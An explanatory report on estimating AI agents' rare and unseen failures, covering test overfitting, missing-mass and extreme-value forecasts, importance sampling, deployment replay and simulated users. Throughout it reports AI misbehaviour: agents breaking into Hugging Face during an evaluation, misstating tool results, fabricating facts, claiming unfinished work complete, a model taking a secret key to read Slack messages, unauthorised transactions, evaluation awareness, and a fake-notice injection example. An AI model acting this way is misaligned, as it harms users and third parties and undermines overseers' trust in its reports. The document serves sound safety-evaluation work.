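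### Repeated tuning makes the score overstate progress

Trivedy describes tests as "training data for agents." When engineers keep changing an agent until it passes its tests, its score on them is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new cases. The same is true of Pioneer Agent's 99.3% on failures from its own training data. If passing all 300 tests was the condition for release, the shop can learn from the 100% score only that the engineers met the condition.

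Chance can inflate the test score even when nobody has fitted the agent to particular cases. Suppose the agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and an engineer tries 20 new wordings of its instructions, none of which changes that rate. She runs each version on 100 test cases. If the errors are random, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average. She ships that version and reports a gain of five points, but the agent still handles 90% of customers' requests correctly.

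A problem Anthropic had in April 2026 may be related. To make Claude Code less wordy, engineers added an instruction that limited most final replies to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25. They tested it for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations they ran, and released it on 16 April. They later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company does not say that it had tuned the instruction against the original tests, so the case might only show that those tests were too narrow.

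A team can reduce the problem by holding back some tests and running them only on a finished version. The kind of fix also matters. Changing the lookup tool to return the amount paid for each item should help with orders outside the tests, whereas choosing between near-identical wordings by their scores mostly rewards luck. Held-back tests become less useful with reuse, because each time the team rejects a version for failing them, the results influence the next version. How much reuse inflates the scores of deployed agents is uncertain, and this is probably the least well documented of the six premises.

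### Some failures are too costly to wait for

Retroactive fixing can begin only after a failure has happened at least once. The harm from that first failure is small if the agent overpays someone by $20, but it could be severe if the agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner who claims to be checking on a parcel.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Tests built from traces of this attack may help prevent a second one, but the first had already harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation.

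Traces can give some warning of failures that have not happened yet. Before an agent reveals a customer's address, it may request one it does not need, and the customer database may refuse. A team that sees the refusal in the trace can treat it as seriously as a real leak. This works only if somebody reads the trace and a safeguard was already in place, since otherwise the first attempt could succeed.

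For the most expensive failures, it is better to limit what the agent can do. The shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above $100 protects it against many mistakes that nobody has observed or imagined. Such a limit takes staff time, causes delays, and does not improve the agent's judgment, but the shop does not need to know in advance how the agent would go wrong.

### How much the argument matters

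All six premises are true to some degree. Whether they should worry the shop depends largely on how its failures are distributed.

Suppose the agent has 200 types of failure, each occurring once in 20,000 runs. The total failure rate is 200/20,000, or 1%, which means 1,000 failures a day. The team reads 1,000 randomly chosen traces and finds about ten failures, nearly all of different types. It diagnoses and fixes every one perfectly, then writes ten tests, which the agent passes. About 190 types remain, so the failure rate is now about 0.95%.

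Now suppose one type causes 90% of all failures and the other 199 share the rest. The same review still finds about ten failures, but about nine of them are of that type. Fixing it reduces the failure rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

| | 200 equally common types | One type causes nine-tenths of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a day before the review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures found in 1,000 traces | about 10 | about 10 |
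| Types found | about 10 | about 2 |
| Test score after the fixes | 100% | 100% |
| Failures a day after the fixes | about 950 | about 100 |

The test score is the same in both cases, although one agent fails more than nine times as often as the other. How often failures repeat in the sample gives a clue to how many types remain unseen. Ten failures that are all different suggest that many more types remain, and statisticians have used this idea to build estimators of unseen failures.

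There is some evidence that real agents differ in how concentrated their failures are. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations were spread across several areas, including the company's policy, the actions taken and the customer's intentions. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 78% of violations were in two areas, breaking the policy and misstating it. These areas are broad, and each could contain dozens of failure types that need separate fixes. Even so, the results suggest that a shop cannot assume either pattern, and that changing the model might change the pattern.

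Repeated reviews can also remove most of the failures in the case with 200 types, even though a single review finds few of them. If the team reads 1,000 new traces every week, which is roughly a full-time job for one person, and fixes every failure it finds, about 15 of the 200 types will remain after a year and the failure rate will be about 0.07%. Sustained retroactive fixing can therefore work well even when failures are spread across many types, provided that reviewers recognise every failure they read, every fix works, and nothing else changes.

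The other premises make those conditions unlikely. If reviewers cannot recognise half of the failure types because the outputs look right, the failure rate stays above 0.5% however many traces they read. If new products, tools and models add two failure types a week, the number of types never falls much below 40, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.2%. Both rates would still be much better than the original 1%.

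### What a passing score is evidence of

Williams and colleagues tested fairly directly how well observed failures predict later behaviour. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave, and compares successive models' scores on them. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next. The scores correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of the 13, about as often as chance would. Forecasts based on a random sample of ordinary conversations were right in 12.

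There are only thirteen cases, and they test what a chatbot writes rather than what an agent does with its tools. But the result fits the argument that prompts an old model failed on are an unrepresentative sample of what people ask, and that a new model may have trouble with quite different ones.

Tests built from observed traces are still useful because they catch old mistakes that return. Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 simple tasks based on real failures, and expects regression tests to pass nearly every time, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken. It also warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" if they do not match how people use the product, and that a test set with a 100% score does not show what to improve.

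A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but passing all 300 does little to show that the agent is reliable. The shop should use the tests to block releases that bring back old mistakes. To estimate how often the agent fails, the shop should count failures in a new random sample of conversations, checking each refund against the order instead of trusting the agent's closing message.

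## Estimating the rate of failures not yet seen

Suppose the shop reads a new random sample of 300 conversations, checks each refund against its order, and finds none in which the agent paid the wrong customer. The agent may still make this mistake, because the sample covers only 0.3% of a day's conversations. Statistical methods can put an upper limit on how common the mistake is, estimate how often the agent fails in ways nobody has seen, and forecast how likely a particular failure becomes as the agent handles more requests. More ambitious estimates require more assumptions.

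### When a sample contains no failures

If the agent pays the wrong customer in a fraction p of conversations, the probability that a sample of 300 independent conversations includes no such payment is (1 − p)^300. This probability is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller for any higher p. A team that finds no such payment in the sample can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

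For the refund agent, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 wrong payments a day. The true number may be far lower, but 300 conversations are too few to show it. To lower the bound to ten a day, the team would need 30,000 conversations without a wrong payment. One wrong payment among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble live traffic, and that reviewers recognise the failure when they see it. Thirty conversations replayed ten times each do not count as 300 independent runs. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles to 2%.

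The rule does not apply to the 300 tests in the shop's evaluation dataset, because they are not a random sample and engineers changed the agent until it passed them.

### Counting the types seen only once

Most samples do contain failures, and how often each type repeats can be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next run shows a type of behaviour absent from all runs examined so far. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs.

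Suppose reviewers read 500 random traces, count all the correct conversations as one type, and sort the rest by failure type. Twelve failure types occur exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 12/500, or 2.4%, so at 100,000 conversations a day, about 2,400 would involve a failure type that the reviewers have not yet seen.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 500 traces in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 499. The type is missing for 12 traces, the ones whose type occurred only once. The next conversation should be of an unseen type about as often, or 12 times in 500.

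The estimate can distinguish the two agents that had the same perfect test score in the earlier example. For the agent with 200 equally common failure types, about ten types appear exactly once in 1,000 traces, which gives an estimated missing mass of 1%, close to the true figure of 0.95%. For the agent with one dominant type, perhaps one other type appears once, which gives 0.1%, also about right. At these rates, a reviewer would find a new failure type about every 100 traces, or three hours of reading, for the first agent and about every 33 hours for the second.

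These counts are small, so chance affects them a lot. The 12 types could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give 1.6% or 3.2%. The team also can't calculate the exact expected error, because the formula that *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives for it depends on the true probability of every type, which the team does not know.

Software testers have used the same estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They want to know how much reassurance a week of fuzzing provides if it finds no vulnerability. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey of a rainforest missed. Each input corresponds to an animal, and the path it takes through the program, or the crash it causes, corresponds to its species. Böhme tested the method on six security-critical programs, with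 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones discovered, rather than at random.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that security assessors report the estimate as residual risk, the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability they missed. The proposal covers only attackers whose resources are similar to or less than the assessor's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. Likewise, the shop's estimate of the missing mass from ordinary customers' conversations does not apply to a fraudster who deliberately tries things that those customers never do.

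Agent failures are also harder to sort into types than program failures. Software can record exactly which path an input took, but reviewers have to decide whether a miscalculated percentage voucher and a miscalculated fixed-sum voucher are the same failure. If they split types finely, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. If they merge the 12 types that each occurred once into six that each occurred twice, the estimate falls to zero. Consistently sorting failures by the fix they need reduces this problem.

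If a trace can contain two failures, such as a wrong amount and a false statement about the policy, the formula estimates the average number of new failure types per run rather than the chance that a run contains at least one. Like the rule of three, it covers only failures that reviewers can recognise, and only in the version of the agent that produced the traces.

### Forecasting the worst case of a known failure

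So far each run has counted as either a success or a failure. But an agent that handled two messages correctly might fail on the first once in 1,000 attempts and have no realistic chance of failing on the second. Jones and colleagues developed a method that uses this difference in risk to forecast failures across many more runs than were tested.

They define a query's elicitation probability p as the probability that the model's output shows a particular behaviour. For the shop, the behaviour could be revealing another customer's address, and the queries could be messages from people trying to get one. The team can measure p for a message by running it many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the team can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment in that sentence.

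The team then converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities near zero. A probability of 0.0006 has a score of about −2, and a probability of 0.48 has a score of about 0.3.

Let S(t) be the share of messages that score above t. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three general forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, under which the logarithm of S(t) is approximately a straight line at high scores:

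log S(t) = at + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst case among n messages, they find the score that a share 1/n of messages exceed. Setting S(t) to 1/n gives:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Their paper prints the final formula with the sign of b reversed, but the line before it implies the version above.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages asking for another customer's address, and the fitted line has a = −2 and b = −10.908.

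| Number of messages | Forecast score of the worst message | Probability that the agent reveals the address |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −0.85 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

If the team had run each of the 1,000 messages once, it would almost certainly have seen no leak. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 such messages would include one that causes a leak about half the time. Including the risk from the other messages, the fitted line implies between three and four leaks in total. The 100,000 includes only messages of this kind, and if the shop receives 100 of them a day, it will take nearly three years to receive that many.

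On this line, the tenth-worst of the 1,000 messages has a probability of only about 7 in 100 billion, which is too low to measure by running the message repeatedly. A team with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the probability of one exact sentence, but an agent can leak an address in many different wordings and after many sequences of tool calls.

### How accurate the forecasts were

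Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions, and the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models, including two without safety training, would respond with a specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

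In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

| Forecast | Average error of the method, as a factor | Average error of the log-normal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful sentence for the worst query | 47 | 230 |
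| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in the whole deployment | 19 | 330 |
| Share of assistant instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

An average error of a factor of 47 is less bad than it sounds, because some of the probabilities were extremely small. But a shop could not rely on a forecast this imprecise to tell whether a leak is likely or merely possible. In the results section, 72% of the worst-query forecasts are within a factor of ten of the truth. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues give a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They describe the experiment as using test sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, so it is unclear how the two figures relate.

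The summary also gives an average error of 0.05 for the worst-case probability of a misaligned choice, against 0.12 for the comparison method. Many of the cases in this average were easy, because the test set already contained instructions that made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In the cases without such instructions, where a developer needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

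The most realistic test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response with a key harmful word anywhere in it. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each query. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three for assuming that the worst case would stay the same as in the test set. In some cases, the worst query became more likely than not to produce a harmful response only at the larger scale, and the method predicted this 75% of the time. The test stopped at 10,000 queries.

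None of these experiments involved an agent working through several steps with tools, and the worst-query tests extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. The test queries came from the same source as the later queries, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. A developer can draw test queries from recent traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT, but this does not help with attacks that nobody has tried yet.

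### When the forecast is too high or too low

The worst-query forecasts for harmful sentences were too low only 34% of the time, so they were more often too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method itself tends to over-predict. A line fitted to ten noisy scores is usually too flat, so it reaches any given share of messages at too high a score. This happens even if the true relationship is perfectly straight, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further. In the shop's example, a rough correction would lower the forecast for 100,000 messages from 0.48 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

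Over-prediction might lead the shop to delay a launch or add unnecessary safeguards. Under-prediction is more dangerous, and it can happen when a rare group of queries is much worse than the rest.

Suppose one in 5,000 people seeking an address pastes in a fake notice from the courier's system, and the agent falls for it 90% of the time. There is an 82% chance that none of the shop's 1,000 test messages includes such a notice. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line forecasts a worst case of 0.10 among 10,000 messages. But 10,000 messages have an 86% chance of including at least one fake notice, so the true worst case is probably 0.90. A better-fitting line would not help, because the test scores contain no information about the fake notices.

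Schwarzer and Niekum also examined real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, using five measures such as reply length and toxicity. Their forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000 were, on average, too high for four of the measures and too low for the fifth. The size of the errors also varied widely, so no single correction would work for every behaviour.

One proposed solution is to train the model further so that its failures become easier to forecast. The training procedure repeatedly splits a set of tasks into a small test group and a larger deployment group, forecasts the worst scores in the larger group, and adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error, called the forecastability loss. A model could reduce this loss by failing more often in a regular pattern, so the procedure blocks adjustments that would increase a task's failure risk. It also penalises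 changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Two small experiments tested this approach. In the first, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had a secret password in its instructions, and users tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks, so a test group of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained some. Training this way reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced it by a factor of less than 20. It made the probability of a leak similarly low, but changed the model's other behaviour much more.

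In the second experiment, a program had to cross an 8×8 grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training reduced it by about the same amount, a factor of 15. After a simple statistical correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

These results deserve caution for two reasons. First, when the password experiment was repeated with an 8-billion-parameter model, in only three runs, the improvement was only about 1.4-fold, partly because the original forecasts were already better. Second, the training data included the rare, dangerous cases. The final tests used new passwords and new grids, but the same kinds of attack and trap. A shop could train on fake courier notices only if it already knew about them, so the experiments do not show that the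 method protects against an unknown group.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The extreme-value method depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many attempts to measure when they are small. If a message succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing no successes.

Importance sampling requires fewer attempts because it makes the failure artificially common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. The paper samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the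 unsafe version leaks an address in 20% of attempts, and each leaking answer is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's probability of leaking an address is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

On benchmarks of harmful requests, flattery and false statements, the estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, which is still far higher than the 7 in 100 billion in the shop's example.

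Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. A language model judged the answers, and even rare errors could inflate the figures for 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

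Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a team can't infer much about similar messages from one message and has to measure many. Angell and colleagues combine their measurements with extreme value theory to forecast the harm from unseen requests. Jones and colleagues had suggested this combination to make their own method more efficient.

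The main weakness of importance sampling is that the unsafe version must fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes leaks addresses in a delivery estimate, but the unsafe version almost always leaks them in its first sentence, a few hundred samples will probably miss the leaks in delivery estimates, and the calculated failure rate will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that building a good unsafe version generally requires the information the method is supposed to supply. Angell and colleagues' approach also needs access to the model's internals, which a shop using a closed model does not have.

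Research in this area is developing quickly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) appeared in September. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe the field as being at an early stage. They distinguish estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what those events look like.

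### What an estimate leaves unknown

A missing mass of 2.4% might be a good reason for the shop to postpone a launch in another country or to keep human approval for large refunds. But the engineers cannot use it to write a test or a fix, because it doesn't identify the failures. The 2,400 conversations a day might involve refunds split across two cards, delivery charges in a foreign currency, or customers' addresses. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are, since a clumsy apology and a leaked address each count as one new type.

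Jones and colleagues' method can show that a behaviour is becoming dangerous before anyone has seen it happen, which retroactive fixing cannot do. But the team must first name the behaviour, write queries that might cause it, and have a way of recognising it. Suppose the shop's judge checks the agent's replies for addresses. A caller asks whether a parcel is still going to 14 Mill Lane, and the agent answers "Yes, that's right." The judge passes the reply because it contains no address, and the forecast stays low however many such messages the team tests. The team will probably not learn that the agent confirms guesses until somebody reads a conversation in which it did so, with a real or simulated customer.

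## Finding failures before deployment by simulation and search

A team can find unknown failures before real customers encounter them. It can replay old conversations with a new version of the agent, have a language model play the customer, or work backwards from a harm to the events that could cause it. The team can then repair these failures the same way it repairs those found in traces, but before anyone loses money.

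### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose the shop is about to move its refund agent to a newer model. It has millions of past conversations, but the old model wrote the replies in them. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, keeps the customers' messages and replaces the reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

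1. Sample messages at random from recent conversations, and discard everything that came after each one.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Audit the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions that tell a grading model how to recognise each kind.
5. Count how often each kind appears. This rate is the forecast.
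6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

If the graders changed between the forecast and the check, nobody could tell whether the model or the measurement caused a difference. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI says it had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had previously reused real conversations to estimate rates of forbidden content for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, by having each model answer ordinary recent ones. A December 2025 post on production evaluations supplied most of the other categories that Williams and colleagues track.

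Their study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine included presenting unfinished work as complete and misstating what a tool had returned.

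The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted these forecasts to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Across the three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

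| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results would have been very useful, since it predicted that a common form of deception would triple. For fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted large falls, but the rates rose.

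A simpler forecast, which needs no simulation, is that every rate will stay the same. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but a statistical test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The test gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled its good forecast for tool results. An earlier version of the analysis looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20) because the researchers had registered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. They found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

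The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by at least half, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. This is encouraging because developers most need to know about large changes. However, the assumption of no change does badly on large changes by definition. A team also learns which rates have changed a lot only after release, so it can't use this result to decide which forecasts to trust.

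The simulation's clearest success was against OpenAI's difficult prompts. It predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in harmful content, while the difficult prompts predicted only 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict a change in either direction. The 13 changes also come from all three releases combined. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, the simulation was right about all four large changes and the difficult prompts about two. With small changes included, each method was right in seven of nine cases.

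### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found it before that model's release. The audit replayed messages from GPT-5 users to the new model, whose responses showed the failure. GPT-5 did not do this, so reading its traces would not have revealed the problem.

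This is good evidence that replay can reveal unknown failures, but it is a single case. The researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit. It was also the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the deployments they studied, so a rarer one would have been harder to find.

The same behaviour caused the 21-fold forecasting error for GPT-5.4. An audit can succeed by finding a few examples, but estimating the rate accurately requires a simulation that triggers the behaviour as often as real use does. Williams and colleagues think the error arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

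A team can measure this kind of error by replaying a released model on its own past conversations. Any difference between the model's rate of misbehavior in the replay and its rate in deployment comes from the simulation. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and again found a median error of 1.5. It now compares the old and new models inside the same simulation, so that errors affecting both partly cancel. Using this comparison, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of that model, would claim unfinished work was complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

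### Whether the model can recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Many tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or require a file named solution.py. A model might recognise a test of the refund agent from an order numbered 12345.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its earlier work as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from every conventional test set. They also measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of runs in conventional tests.

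In a post on metagaming, OpenAI warns that when developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into tests and improve the model against them, they may select for models that behave well only when they expect monitoring. The post does not show that this has happened, but it does show that reasoning about being tested can grow without anyone intending it. During one stage of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

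Replay avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested, because the customer's message is real. However, a reply to the forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors can still make a model suspicious, in both simulation and real use. The reply gives no data, but the idea is plausible, and agents often encounter such errors.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder when the agent calls tools. If the shop's candidate model requests a refund during a replay, the real payment system must not send the money, but the model's next step depends on what the system returns. The candidate may also look up something the old model didn't, so the trace has no result to reuse.

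For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' results. They gave this model the original trace, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. The model could also run commands in the copy, so some results were real.

They tested realism on a sample of runs by OpenAI's own staff, drawn from a pool of about 120,000. A judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about what guessing would give. The 49.5% figure may be optimistic because the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds using this kind of judge. With newer models and a newer judge, the error rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6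 Astra.

The simulation of coding work has passed one rough check. It predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of staff use found increases similar in size to those predicted.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later trial on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the flagged Astra runs, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

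The halved count is probably a real improvement, but two findings in the system card weaken the evidence for it. First, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags without the tasks where either model showed this awareness. Second, OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, where Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information. This is harder to correct for, because the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour.

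The refund agent has fewer tools, and a copy of the shop's order database could replace most of them. The copy would have to record each simulated refund. Otherwise the agent could request a second refund, look up the order, and find no sign of the first.

### Replay without private conversations

A shop launching its first agent has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could substitute, using 100,000 from WildChat that people had with much older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Old public conversations are therefore better than nothing for forecasting another chatbot's failures, though this result may not extend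 to other agents.

They are much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the experiment with five models and examined six categories closely related to agents' work, such as misstating tool results. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest. The exact figure is doubtful because it is difficult to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. But WildChat contains few situations like those agents face, and about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

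If the shop's staff used to answer refund requests by chat, those chats would probably be a better starting point. Customers may write differently to a person than to an agent, but they would at least be asking about jackets and vouchers.

### What replay cannot find

Replay can find a new model's failures only in situations that users have already created. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for exchanging goods, the old conversations contain no messages from customers who have just learned that their replacement is out of stock.

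The fixed messages also limit how far a conversation can go. If the new model asks whether the customer still has the packaging, which the old model never asked, the trace contains no answer, so a replay has to stop or invent one. In OpenAI's simulations, the model generates only one turn, although a coding agent's turn can include many tool calls. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but simulating several turns may matter more for an agent whose failures develop over a whole conversation, for example when a customer argues until the agent makes an exception.

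Using more computing power to replay more old conversations helps find rare failures, but only those the old conversations can trigger. OpenAI says its method could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million and a 63% chance in a replay of ten million. If the failure requires a tool that did not exist when customers wrote their messages, replaying more conversations will not reveal it.

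To look further, the team has to create new situations.

### Simulated users

A team can test an agent by having a second language model play the user. For the refund agent, the team might tell the model to play a customer who wants a refund for two jackets, one damaged and the other worn several times, and who will not mention the wear unless asked. The model writes the customer's first message, the agent replies, and the conversation continues until one side ends it. Unlike a replayed customer, the simulated customer can answer the question about packaging. Software then checks which refunds went through.

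OpenAI uses simulated users to test extended conversations about mental health and self-harm. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and the graders check every message from the model instead of only the last. These are the percentages of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies:

| Topic | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5 | 82.0 | 99.1 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 98.5 | 91.5 | 95.3 |
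| Self-harm | 97.7 | 86.8 | 85.6 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on all three topics. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on mental health but not on self-harm. Testing only one of these topics would have given a misleading picture of the upgrade. The results do not show how often real users receive such messages, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly.

The simulated customer may also be unrealistic. A language model might explain its problem clearly and stay on the subject, while a real customer sends half a sentence, a blurred photograph and then nothing for an hour. A team can tell the model to imitate this, but only after noticing it. The team also chooses the roles, so running the customer with two jackets 1,000 times produces many versions of that dispute, but probably none in which someone pastes in a fake notice from the courier.

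### Generated scenarios

Teams can also vary the agent's surroundings. They choose a harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and build an environment that makes the harm tempting, or easy to cause by accident. A scenario for the shop could include two customers with the same name, a manager's ambiguous note, and an account with more permissions than the agent needs. A language model can write hundreds of variants of this scenario.

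OpenAI tested its models this way in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. Each task had a safe way to finish, along with traps such as unclear instructions or files with similar names. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval, and gives the following rates of harmful outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
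|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

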